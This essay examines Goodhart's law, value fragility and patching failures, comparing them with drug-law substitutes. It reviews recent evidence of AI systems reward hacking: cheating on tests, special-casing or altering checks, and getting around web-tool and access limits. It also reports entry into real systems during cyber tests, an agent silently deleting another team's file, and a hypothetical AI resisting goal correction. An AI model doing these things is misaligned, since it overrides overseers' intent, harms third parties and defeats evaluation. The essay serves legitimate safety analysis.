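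Thomas and Kwa call the first result "catastrophic" only in the sense that the optimization achieves nothing. As long as the error is independent of the true value, selecting for a high score can't do worse than random choice. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) found that heavy-tailed errors remain a problem even when training penalizes a model for diverging from a trusted one.

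El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study the same set-up and calculate how well the proxy tracks the true value among the highest-scoring options. Their results depend on the pair of distributions.

| True value | Error | Result of ever stricter selection |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | True value keeps rising, but the correlation among top scores slowly fades |
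| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Exponential | True value rises, then levels off |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Power law | True value rises, then falls back to the average |
| Power law with the heavier tail | Power law | The proxy remains an excellent guide |
| Power law | Power law with the heavier tail | The correlation among top scores becomes negative |

A reader can tell little about which row applies from a high overall correlation between proxy and true value. Suppose that correlation is 0.99. If the errors are heavy-tailed, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest as a rough guide that selecting fewer than the top 14% of options can be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995. If the errors are normal, their formula implies that a correlation of 0.99 remains useful until selection reaches roughly one option in fifty billion.

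The outcome can be much worse than a random choice if the error depends on the true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of true value, but its tail is heaviest where the true value is lowest. The highest scores then come mostly from terrible options, and the expected true value falls without limit as selection gets stricter.

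El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a system that recommends content to a user whose tastes shift towards what it has already shown them. The designers' measure underestimates how quickly the tastes shift. Across 100,000 versions of the system, the measure and the user's real satisfaction have a correlation of 0.8. The version with the best measured score, 61,099, has a real score of only 986, while the best real score is 56,539. The simulation shows how feedback between a system and its users can produce large errors that nobody built in, though they don't offer it as strong evidence about real systems.

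Nobody knows which kind of tail the errors in a powerful AI's goal would have. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that for general-purpose AI, harm from continued optimization is a plausible default, because human preferences have many dimensions and the error can grow along any that the proxy leaves unconstrained. They add that nobody can find in advance the point where optimization becomes harmful, because that would require measuring the true value, and people use a proxy because they can't measure it. The second point is stronger than the first. Ignorance about the tail is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't make a heavy tail likely.

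Other recent work warns against treating harm as inevitable. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that the effect of optimizing a proxy depends on the proxy, the available choices and the environment. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) finds that some errors even help. Under a common way of training language models, training can get stuck on mediocre answers, so a reward that underrates a mediocre answer can lead to the best answer sooner than the accurate reward does.

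Independence is also the least realistic assumption in these models. Thomas and Kwa consider using human ratings to select plans for AI safety research. More complicated plans probably have larger effects and are harder to judge, so a plan's quality and the error in its rating would not be independent. In some cases the connection helps, since a formal proof can be both very good and easy to check. Without independence, the result depends mostly on how good the most overrated options are. The argument for edge instantiation is a reason to expect them to be bad, because they tend to be strange options in which the AI has sacrificed something else to raise the score.

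### Is value fragile?

The fragility of value is the claim that a strong optimizer with slightly wrong values would bring about a worthless future. It combines two questions that are easy to confuse: how large the errors in an AI's values will be, and how much harm an error of a given size does.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue mainly that the errors will be large. Evolution shaped people to seek food rich in energy, yet people invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides almost no energy. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to give a superintelligence preferences that are just as oddly related to its training goals. They think the most efficient way to satisfy such preferences would almost certainly not involve happy, free people. If they are right about the size of the errors, their conclusion doesn't depend on small errors being disastrous.

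Katja Grace disagrees about which errors to expect. In *But exactly how complex and fragile*, Grace compares leaving consciousness out of a description of human values to leaving nostrils out of a description of a face, a kind of mistake people make when they write descriptions by hand. A machine-learning system trained on many faces also represents them imperfectly, but the faces it produces usually look very much like faces. Grace therefore guesses that learned values, even if somewhat wrong, would preserve far more of what people care about than values written by hand.

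This is a good reply to examples in which a whole value is missing, but producing a typical face is easier than finding the image that a face detector scores highest. Researchers can often find images that a neural network confidently misclassifies, called adversarial examples. A reader's comment on Arbital's page suggests that Goodhart's curse is largely this problem. If an AI relies on a neural network to recognise what people value, its search for high-scoring states of the world can find ones that people don't value. Grace's comparison therefore applies best to an AI that acts much like its training examples, and less well to one that searches for the highest score by its learned values. Grace also accepts that imperfect values would be a big problem if an AI suddenly took over the world, though not obviously one that would destroy all value.

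Thorstad thinks that arguments for catastrophe shift between a weak claim and a strong one. It would not be surprising if AI agents were misaligned to some degree, but an argument that they will disempower humanity needs much stronger misalignment. The example of the four goods supports this objection, since a goal with one weight cut in half is misaligned but barely harms people. The example also shows the objection's limits, because we can't infer the degree of misalignment from the size of the errors in the weights. The goal whose weights were off by only 1% was far more harmful because it lacked diminishing returns.

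The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises a different problem in *An even deeper atheism* (2024). The abstract argument for fragility applies to humans as well as machines, and people's values differ. If any small difference in values makes an optimized future worthless, then each of us should expect a future optimized by another human to be worthless too. Few people believe this about their friends. Anyone who makes the argument must either accept this bleak view of other people or explain why differences among humans are less dangerous than differences between humans and an AI.

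One explanation is that people would agree if they thought for long enough. This might be true, but nobody has shown it, and if value is as fragile as the argument assumes, even a small remaining disagreement would be disastrous.

Another explanation is that humans mostly care about the same things but weight them differently. The reader who compared Goodhart's curse to adversarial examples speculates that an AI optimizing a friend's values would go wrong less badly for this reason. The four goods partly support this, because differences in weight do little harm as long as both people's values have diminishing returns. But this also weakens the case for fragility in AI, since an AI that learned the same values with somewhat different weights would be no more dangerous than the friend.

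One can also accept Carlsmith's conclusion for some humans. A person who believes that only the total amount of pleasure matters, with no diminishing returns, might use unlimited power to fill the universe with brains fixed at maximum pleasure. Someone who values freedom and friendship would find that future nearly worthless, even though the two might agree on almost every everyday decision. Ordinary people have never had the power to pursue their values that far, so their record of living together is little evidence of what would happen if they did.

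## Why does forbidding bad options one at a time fail, and when does it work?

People can try to fix an AI's flawed goal by waiting until they notice the AI planning something terrible, adding a rule against it, and repeating this for each new terrible plan. In his discussion of nearest unblocked strategies, Yudkowsky argues that this process tends not to end, and that in the meantime it makes the AI look safer than it is.

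Arbital explains the argument through a story about an AI whose goal is human happiness. The story generously assumes that the programmers can see the AI's plans in advance and that the AI does not deceive them. At first it organizes files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. The programmers give it more computing power, and it thinks of giving people heroin. They add a penalty of 100 points for that, so it plans to give people cocaine. They penalize every drug they can name, and it starts to research a new one. They penalize forcing any psychoactive drug on people, and it plans a machine that will do so instead. Later it plans to pay people to do it, and then to run an advertising campaign for heroin.

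Once the AI is penalized for persuading people to use drugs, it goes back to taking out the garbage, and the problem seems solved. By the time it thinks of altering people's brains to produce extreme levels of natural opiates, it is capable enough to stop anyone from editing its goal.

Every round follows the same steps. The best available option under the goal U₁ is X₁, which people dislike, so they add a penalty P₁, making the AI's new goal U₂ = U₁ − P₁. The best option under U₂ is acceptable until the AI becomes able to consider more options. The new best option is then X₂, which differs from X₁ only enough to avoid the penalty.

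The table shows a simplified version in which the AI knows all five options from the start. An option loses 100 points if any ban covers it, and the score of the option the AI chooses is in bold.

| Option | No ban | Ban on heroin | Ban on all known drugs | Ban on giving people any drug | Ban on paying others to do so |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give people heroin | **100** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Give people cocaine | 98 | **98** | −2 | −2 | −2 |
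| Give people a new drug | 96 | 96 | **96** | −4 | −4 |
| Pay others to give people heroin | 93 | 93 | 93 | **93** | −7 |
| Tell jokes and help with chores | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | **20** |

The first three bans lower the AI's score by only 7 points in total and barely help people. The fourth produces the behaviour the programmers wanted, because their bans now cover every option that scores more than 20. If the AI then thinks of altering brains, which scores 99, it will switch to that. It can even return to heroin, because a penalty of 100 no longer deters it once it finds a way of giving people heroin that scores more than 120.

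Bans work only if they cover every available option that scores higher than the best acceptable one. Suppose there are 1,000 such options, and each has a 1% chance of escaping all the bans. If these chances are independent, the bans have about one chance in 23,000 of covering all 1,000. If each option has only a 0.1% chance of escaping, the bans still fail about 63% of the time. In practice the chances are not independent, because a ban on one well-chosen category can cover thousands of options, and one gap can let thousands through.

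The next choice tends to be similar to the forbidden one because similar options usually share whatever made the forbidden one score well. Cocaine, for example, makes people feel good for much the same reasons as heroin. But a maximizer chooses by score, so the next-best option can use quite different means.

In Arbital's example of the AI that floods a workplace while filling a cauldron, its makers forbid it to move more than 50 kilograms of material in total. Four ten-litre buckets of water weigh about 40 kilograms, so the limit still allows the intended job. The limit also stops the AI from flooding the workplace directly. But the AI's score still rises with the amount of water, so it moves less than 50 kilograms to build machines that build more machines, and these flood the workplace.

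### Tic-tac-toe, chess and the real world

According to Arbital, near substitutes are likely to keep appearing only under certain conditions. The AI must search for ways to reach its goal, so that when one is blocked it may find another. A program that follows a fixed script doesn't search, so if someone deletes a step, the program runs without it.

Forbidding options one at a time fails only if the AI also works in a domain too rich for people to describe all the options similar to a forbidden one. For example, people who forbid heroin can't check every chemical that might work almost like it. In tic-tac-toe, people who forbid an AI to play in the centre can check the other eight squares and confirm that none of them works almost like the centre while escaping the definition of "centre".

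Finally, people must lack an exact test of what they want. Chess is far too complicated for anyone to list the good moves, but a chess program doesn't need an endless series of patches, because its makers can define checkmate exactly. Arbital contrasts this with a very early program that keeps throwing its queen onto the right edge of the board for strange reasons. If its makers forbid that, it may well throw the queen onto the left edge for the same reasons. Such a program may have an exact definition of a win but still be bad at evaluating the moves that lead to one.

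No such test exists for a good human life. People would like to tell an AI to make them happy "but not in some weird, bad way", which may feel like a simple instruction. Arbital compares it to the word "poisonous", which is easy to say even though the set of poisonous molecules has an extremely complicated boundary. The set of things that count as "bad" is even more complicated. An AI with complete values could follow the instruction, which would then replace all the patches. Patching is an attempt to manage without complete values, and it runs into the same difficulty as writing those values down.

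On Arbital, Yudkowsky also doubts that people could mark enough examples as "not what we meant" to cover the whole set. That objection is weaker now than when he wrote the page, because language models have learned what people mean by "poisonous" or "bad" well enough to judge many options that nobody has listed. A ban that relied on a model's judgement would therefore cover far more than a list of drugs. But a strong search could still find options that the model misjudges, as happens with adversarial examples.

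### How drug laws fared

Arbital notes that people who obey the law often respond to a ban by doing something very similar that is still legal, though it calls them a poor analogy for algorithms. Drug law is a good test of this because governments have tried both narrow bans and much broader ones against chemists who look for substitutes.

Synthetic cannabinoids are laboratory-made drugs that act on the same parts of the brain as cannabis. According to the ACMD, the council that advises the British government on drugs, small changes to a molecule can produce a vast number of easily made drugs with similar effects. In 2009 the ACMD warned that laws against specific substances would probably always lag behind the drugs on sale. It proposed banning whole classes of molecules, including some that nobody had sold yet.

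Europe has since seen bans on named substances lead to replacements. Sellers marketed a drug called HHC as a legal alternative to cannabis. HHC came under international control in December 2025, and the EU drugs agency's *European Drug Report 2026* (EUDA, 2026) lists HHC acetate and HHC-P among its replacements. By the end of 2025 the agency had counted 40 drugs of this kind, all of which appeared since 2022.

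Banning a whole class of drugs works better than banning them one at a time, but chemists can still make drugs that fall outside the class. Britain adopted a class definition for synthetic cannabinoids on the ACMD's 2009 advice, and the ACMD reports that the government broadened it after further advice in 2012 and again in 2016. The second revision was needed because the ACMD had found in 2014 that the law did not cover a new "third generation" of these drugs.

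Each broader definition was also more likely to catch things that nobody wanted to ban. The definition proposed in 2014 included zafirlukast, the active ingredient of a licensed medicine, so the ACMD had to recommend an exemption. According to the ACMD's *Considerations of barriers to research part 1*, the 2016 definition covered many compounds with no psychoactive effect. The government narrowed the definition in 2019 to release some legitimate compounds.

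China's opioid bans show that the next substitute can come from a different drug family. Nitazenes are a family of very strong synthetic opioids that, since 2019, have largely replaced variants of fentanyl in Europe. China first controlled ten of them by name. EUDA's *Rapid drug market shifts create new risks and challenge Europe's preparedness* warned that producers might move to new nitazenes or to another family, such as the orphines. In July 2025 China banned the whole class of nitazenes, and EUDA reports early evidence that this may greatly reduce their supply. It also reports more orphines and considers the ban a likely cause. The ban can't be the only cause, since orphines had reached Europe by 2024. Between June 2024 and January 2026, five EU countries reported 18 deaths of people who had taken orphines.

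Britain went furthest with the Psychoactive Substances Act, which came into force in May 2016. It bans the supply of any substance that can produce a psychoactive effect, with exemptions for substances such as alcohol, nicotine, caffeine and medicines. One aim was to end the "cat and mouse" game in which a slightly different molecule followed every ban. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, published its *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* in 2018. The table compares the last year before the Act with the first year after it.

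| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People aged 16 to 59 in England and Wales who used new psychoactive substances | 244,000 (0.7%) | 143,000 (0.4%) |
| Share of people aged 16 to 24 who used them | 2.6% | 1.2% |
| Substances identified in the UK for the first time | 8 | 8 |
| Different new substances in samples sent to a Welsh testing service | 128 | 73 |

Police forces also reported that 332 retailers had stopped selling these substances. The Act covered the whole country, so the Home Office had no comparison group, but it judged that the Act probably caused the fall in use. Overall drug use had not fallen, and people seemed no less willing to admit to using the new substances. Use of the new substances has remained low, at 0.3% of people aged 16 to 59 in the year to March 2025, according to the ONS, Britain's statistics office.

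The Act did not end the supply. Street dealers took over much of the trade from shops, use in prisons continued or grew, and 17 of 104 British websites announced that they had moved to the EU. New substances kept arriving, although the numbers are too small to show a trend. The Home Office suggests that chemists still had reasons to invent them, because new drugs could avoid the heavier penalties that an older British law set for the drugs it listed, and could also avoid other countries' lists.

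An AI with a large enough penalty in its goal for breaking a rule would have no reason to break it, but might still get around it. The evidence about chemists who invent unlisted drugs is therefore more relevant to AI than the evidence about dealers who sell banned ones. Broader bans seem to have worked fairly well against these chemists. The number of new substances reported in Europe each year fell from 101 in 2014 to 51 in 2017, and it was 50 in 2025. EUDA attributes the fall partly to laws in Europe and in the producing countries. However, the quantity of such drugs that EU authorities seized or recorded as imports reached a record 55 tonnes in 2024, and five substances made up almost 90% of it. Chemists may be inventing fewer drugs because they have already found a few good substitutes.

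### Would anyone build such an AI?

Christiano objects that nobody sensible would build an AI like the one in the happiness story. In his comments on Arbital, he argues that such a design would probably fail for many other reasons too. He sees a goal of the form "do X but not Y" as only one makeshift substitute for what people value, and he finds none of these substitutes promising. If people want something they can't define explicitly, he says, they have to build a system that does not maximize an explicit definition.

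On this view, the story shows that one design fails, but we can learn little from it about AI in general. Christiano adds that AI researchers who dismiss the problem may mean that advanced systems won't have explicit goals. He expects reasonable people to work on designs that might succeed, or that fail for subtle reasons, instead of repairing one that obviously fails.

Christiano proposed AIs that do what they expect an overseer to approve of. Yudkowsky replied that such alternatives will also contain a maximizing search somewhere. He also agreed to state on the page that the problem depends on such a search in a rich domain where people can't write down their values exactly.

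This reply is a prediction about designs that nobody had yet specified, so it doesn't refute Christiano. But developers can also patch systems that have no explicit goal. When they find that a model behaves badly, they often train it not to, and training is a search through possible models. If testers penalize only the bad behaviour they notice, training may settle on similar behaviour that they don't notice. We need experiments to find out how often this happens. The happiness story is therefore a poor prediction of what builders will do, but the same mechanism could still operate in systems very different from the one it describes.

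Arbital's concern about incentives also still holds despite the objection. A company that wants to release a product soon has good reason to patch the problems that are visible today.

### When repeated correction works

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that repeatedly changing an incomplete goal can succeed. In their model where outcomes can become arbitrarily bad, the person sets the robot's proxy goal only once. In another version, the person checks the state of the world at regular intervals of length δ, and each time either gives the robot a new proxy or switches it off.

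This is not enough by itself. Before the first review, a robot might destroy a huge amount of something its proxy omits to gain a tiny amount of something the proxy includes. In the worst case, the person's best option is to switch the robot off at once and gain nothing.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it reduces an omitted attribute only to increase a named one. More exactly, it never moves to a state if another possible state has at least as high a proxy score, changes no attribute by more, and changes at least one by less.

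The person must also choose the proxy well. If the proxy can include only J attributes, the person picks the J with the highest sensitivity, which is the gain in true utility per unit of scarce resources. The person then sets the proxy equal to true utility with every omitted attribute held at its present value. Their Theorem 3 states that, within some distance of the present state, every efficient change that raises this proxy also raises true utility.

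This works because resources can only move from attributes where they do less good to attributes where they do more. The sensitivities change as the robot acts, so the person's choice slowly goes out of date. But for a small change, the gain is proportional to the size of the change while the error grows with its square, so the gain is larger than the error if the change is small enough.

Proposition 4 uses this to limit how fast the robot may change the world. If the rate of change is at most ε and reviews are δ apart, the robot can move the world a distance of at most εδ between reviews. If the guarantee of Theorem 3 holds over that whole distance, true utility rises throughout the interval. The person can then choose a new proxy for the new state and repeat.

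The example of the four goods shows how much the timing of reviews matters. Suppose one good has 70 of the budget of 100 and the others have 10 each, which gives a true value of 11.16. The person names the three scarce goods, and the robot moves units to them from the largest. If the person reviews the result after every 5 units, each good has 25 at the ninth review, and the person can switch the robot off at the best possible true value, 12.88. If the same robot with the same proxy moves 69.99 units before the first review, the true value falls to 5.91.

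The guarantee can also stop applying before people reach the best outcome, because it requires the named attributes to be strictly more sensitive than the rest. Suppose the person can name only two goods in the proxy, and the four goods have shares of 20, 20, 20 and 40. Whichever two scarce goods the person names, the robot may take resources from the third scarce good, which is just as valuable at that point. The process therefore stops at a true value of 12.68.

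Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can get past this point if the robot also holds every omitted attribute fixed. At each review, the person names the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot trades one off against the other. In the example, the first round turns 20 and 40 into 30 and 30. Two more rounds, each pairing a good at 20 with one at 30, bring all four to 25. Under the model's assumptions, this procedure always converges to the best outcome.

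An AI can thus do good indefinitely with a goal that is always incomplete. But complete values are still necessary, and they come from the person who corrects the AI. At each review, that person has to know which of all the things people care about matters most at that point.

These results don't contradict the happiness story, because the story breaks their conditions. The programmers update the goal often, but altering everyone's brain is a far bigger change than taking out the garbage, and by the time the AI considers it, the AI can resist correction. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell state that their solution depends on the robot not hindering people's ability to change its proxy. Yudkowsky allows, on Arbital, that the story might not end in death if the AI kept checking new plans with its users, hid nothing and let them edit its goal, though he would not want to rely on this. British drug law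 before 2016 was revised too slowly, since years passed between changes to its class definition and chemists needed much less time to find a way around it.

### Permitted lists and forbidden lists

Arbital suggests listing what an AI may do instead of what it may not, so that an option nobody has considered is excluded until someone approves it, rather than allowed until someone objects. This matters more as an AI becomes more capable, because it thinks of more options that are new to its makers. If the happiness AI had been permitted only to tell jokes and help with chores, it could not have altered anyone's brain, even though no programmer had thought to forbid that.

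Omissions are also more dangerous in a forbidden list than in a permitted one. A maximizer may choose a harmful option that people left off the forbidden list, whereas leaving a good option off the permitted list only loses its benefits. People can also examine every entry on a permitted list of ten, however many other options the AI can imagine.

But the entries are still categories described in words, and a search can find extreme cases that fit them. "Telling jokes" might include a joke that persuades someone to try heroin. The Psychoactive Substances Act, which bans all psychoactive substances except those on a list of exemptions, had this problem. People accused of supplying nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, argued that their canisters were exempt as medicinal products. The Home Office reports that the Court of Appeal disagreed, because the canisters were not made for medical use and the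 intended supply was purely recreational. Judges could consider the canisters' purpose, but a maximizer applies an exemption exactly as its goal defines it. Arbital therefore recommends conservative categories, drawn narrowly around the cases people have in mind.

Narrow categories make an AI less useful. They suit a job whose acceptable methods people already know, such as filling a cauldron, but work much less well for curing cancer, where people want the AI to find a method nobody has thought of.

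## Do the AI systems of 2025 and 2026 show these patterns?

Both arguments are about AI far more powerful than today's, but if their mechanisms are real, current systems should already show weaker forms of them. Edge instantiation would appear as an extreme outcome, and a nearest unblocked strategy as a workaround, in which a system gets past a rule or an obstacle in another way that people also didn't want. Researchers have recorded thousands of workarounds by recent AI systems but few extreme outcomes, and those extreme outcomes mostly affected a model's writing or its score, not the wider world.

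### Rewards that stop tracking quality

The best measurements of what happens to a proxy under heavy optimization come from training language models. Developers often train a model to score well with a reward model, a second network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the effects of optimizing a language model too far for that score.

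Human ratings are expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the true reward. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used its judgments to train and check smaller reward models, which served as proxies. They then optimized against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model so that its answers score higher.

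They measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence, which expresses how far the model's answers have moved from those it gave at the start. For best-of-n sampling it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward R closely follows

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and

R(d) = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β depend on the proxy and R starts at zero. In both cases the true reward rises and then falls, while the proxy score keeps going up. To take made-up values, let α = 1 and β = ¼ in the first formula. The true reward peaks at 1 when the model picks the best of about 150 answers. By 60,000 answers it has fallen to 0.66, and by about 24 million it is back to zero.

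Gao and colleagues found the best-of-n formula using up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The fall in true reward also shows that the proxy's errors were not independent and normally distributed, since the true reward would then have kept rising. Better proxies and more comparisons helped. But a larger language model did not exploit the proxy more than a smaller one. Its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy score and its true reward was about the same. This is some evidence against the idea that a more capable AI always does more damage with the same flawed goal, although they compared only two sizes of model, both very small by today's standards.

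*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same curve in newer training methods that use no separate reward model. Optimization can exploit simple features such as the length of an answer, but adding a correction for length to the training goal did not relieve the problem and may have made it worse. Theorists are still working out how far developers can safely optimize. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats the limit as depending on how many human comparisons went into the proxy.

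A commercial product has shown a harmless version of the effect. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes how OpenAI built a reward model to give its AI a "Nerdy" personality. This proxy happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, so the AI learned to mention them, though nobody had wanted that. OpenAI then used some of those answers to train further models, and several became fixated on goblins.

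In the BioBlue tests (2025), language models told to keep quantities in balance drifted into maximizing one of them. This looks more like edge instantiation than an overlong answer does, but the cause must be different, because the instructions asked for balance. A maximizer that had adopted those instructions as its goal would have kept the quantities balanced.

### Cheating on tests

Examples of workarounds are much easier to find. AI researchers call it reward hacking when a system gets a high score in a way the task's makers did not intend. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a report by an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes many cases involving OpenAI's model o3. On one large set of software tasks, METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of runs. It was more than 43 times as common on a set of AI research tasks, and on one of those o3 eventually cheated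 in every run. METR suggests that o3 cheated more on the research tasks because it could see the whole scoring program, though those tasks were also harder.

o3 usually understood what people wanted. When METR asked it ten times whether one of its cheating plans fitted the user's intention, o3 answered "no" every time. Human testers had a financial reason to score well on the same tasks, but METR knows of only one who cheated in a similar way.

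METR also added various instructions to one task and ran each version 20 times. Rogero reproduces the results.

| Added instruction | Runs in which o3 planned to cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

With 20 runs each, these differences could easily be chance. The instructions clearly did not solve the problem.

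Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) used a cleaner design in *ImpossibleBench* and got a very different result. They took coding tasks with automatic tests and changed the tests to contradict the written task description. In one version, a single test expects a wrong answer. In the other, two tests expect different answers to the same question. They told the models to follow the description and leave the tests alone, so a model could pass only by cheating.

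OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the complex software tasks that had a single wrong test, but on only 2.9% of short programming problems with the same kind of flaw. Zhong and colleagues then used the contradictory tests under varied conditions.

| Change | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions, short problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions, short problems | o3 | over 85% | 33% |
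| Stricter instructions, complex tasks | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instructions, complex tasks | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Option to stop and ask for a human, complex tasks | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and ask for a human, complex tasks | o3 | 49% | 12% |

The looser instructions only prohibited changing the tests. The strictest ones also told the model to stop and explain the fault if a test was faulty. METR's "do not cheat" instruction gave o3 no such alternative, which may be part of why it had so little effect. The option to ask for a human is not a general solution, since it helped Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 much less than it helped the OpenAI models.

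These results are evidence against the idea that GPT-5 maximizes test scores. It usually chose to ask for a human, an option that a pure score-maximizer would have ignored because asking never passes a test.

### When people block a workaround

If the argument about patches is right, an AI that loses one way of cheating will find a similar one. Zhong and colleagues could check this because they knew how each model cheated. Claude models mostly changed the tests, which broke an explicit rule. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods, including programs that recognise a particular test and return the expected answer. Such programs obey the rule against changing the tests but defeat its purpose, as a nearest unblocked strategy would.

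Zhong and colleagues then let the models read the tests but not change them. This worked particularly well for Claude Opus 4.1, which suggests that it often did not switch to another method of cheating. But other methods remained available, and some models continued to use them. Hiding the tests entirely reduced successful cheating almost to zero, but the models also performed worse on the honest versions of the tasks.

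Other researchers have tried patching over many rounds. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026), one AI searches for ways to cheat on a task and another fixes the flaws that the first one finds. On KernelBench, which tests writing fast programs for graphics chips, this reduced the success rate of known cheating methods from 62% to 0% without making honest solutions fail more often. The researchers took these methods from public reports that they had kept out of the repair process. On Terminal Bench, which has much more varied computing tasks, the rate fell only from 50% to 39%.

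This fits Arbital's condition about rich domains. People can close nearly all the gaps when the tasks are narrow and similar, but far fewer when each task has its own gaps. The repairs also held up against stronger models than the one that helped make them, so a patch need not fail as soon as a somewhat more capable AI comes along. After repairs based on a weaker Gemini model's search for flaws, a stronger Gemini's success rate at exploiting the tasks fell from 76% to 0% on KernelBench and from 39% to 17% on Terminal Bench.

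Many benchmark tasks have loopholes. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports that three leading models found ways to cheat on 22% of 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks, and that they found several different ways on some of those tasks. The researchers had asked the models to cheat, so this figure measures how many tasks are vulnerable, not how often models cheat on their own.

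Rogero describes two less controlled cases from 2026. When the developers of the Qwen models blocked certain actions on GitHub, a site for sharing code, their AI agents tried to get the same result with other commands. At OpenAI, models in training had misused an internal system for over two months before a crash revealed the misuse. OpenAI removed the models' access, repaired the flaws and continued the training. Within days the models had found another way to use the same system, and soon after, they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on their assigned tests.

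The OpenAI case is the closest real systems have come to the story of the happiness AI, because the developers removed one route and the same kind of behaviour soon returned by another. Rogero wrote the overview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded and which has long warned of such failures, so it is a selection of bad cases. We can't learn from it how often a repair worked.

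Penalizing a model for the cheating that a monitor catches is another patch that training can get around. METR cites OpenAI's finding that such penalties sometimes produced cleverer cheating that was harder to detect. METR therefore suggests repairing the scoring program when a monitor finds a cheat, instead of punishing the model.

### Workarounds on real websites

Most of these cases happened in artificial tasks, but AI agents have also worked around restrictions on systems that belong to other people. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models that exploited a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed restricted data and got around the limits of their own web tool. In most cases, the model worked around an obstacle when it should have stopped. Anthropic judged that the cases it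 had found so far did very little harm. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access in its internal evaluations. Cutting off access removes a whole class of options, whereas a patch would have blocked only one website or one trick.

More serious incidents occurred in cybersecurity tests, where the task is to break into something. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In four other incidents, Claude models entered real systems after being told that they were in a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment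 assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe. Such behaviour therefore seems very rare overall, though most of those transcripts probably gave the model little opportunity for it, since only 9.2 million showed enough signs of internet access to need a closer look.

Less serious cheating is common in the same kind of test. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it examined sometimes attempted a forbidden shortcut. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news article about the results, gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. In the worst case, AISI had accidentally made a task impossible, and the model tried so persistently to reach the testing system that it set off a security alert. When AISI later asked the models about their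 cheating, they called it wrong less than half the time.

Ordinary users complain mostly about problems other than reward hacking. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* sorts 3,607 public reports of misbehaving AI agents. About 43% involve overeagerness, 17% destructive actions, and 6% reward hacking. Nobody has verified the reports, and people may not notice when an AI cheats successfully, so the figures are a guide to what users complain about rather than how often each behavior occurs.

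### How often do the strongest models cheat?

One of the strongest models available cheats least often on the reward hacking test in *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a set of safety tests that the security startup Gray Swan made public in December 2026. The test puts AI agents through 25 scenarios involving ordinary work and measures the share of runs in which they cheat. The result is evidence against the idea that strong optimization always leads to workarounds, since the most capable models should then cheat the most.

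| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The figure for Gemini 3.8 Flash comes from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), which also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven of the models with the lowest rates. Gray Swan defines cheating broadly. In one scenario, where the task is to free up space in shared storage, an agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. This is a small example of sacrificing what the goal leaves out, since the request covered space but not the other team's work.

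Models from a single company range from 8% to 63%, so the details of training evidently matter a lot. AISI reached the same conclusion after finding no clear trend with capability in its own tests. Other studies disagree about whether more capable models cheat more. According to Rogero, the software company Cursor found that they generally do, except for OpenAI's GPT models, but on another benchmark they cheated less.

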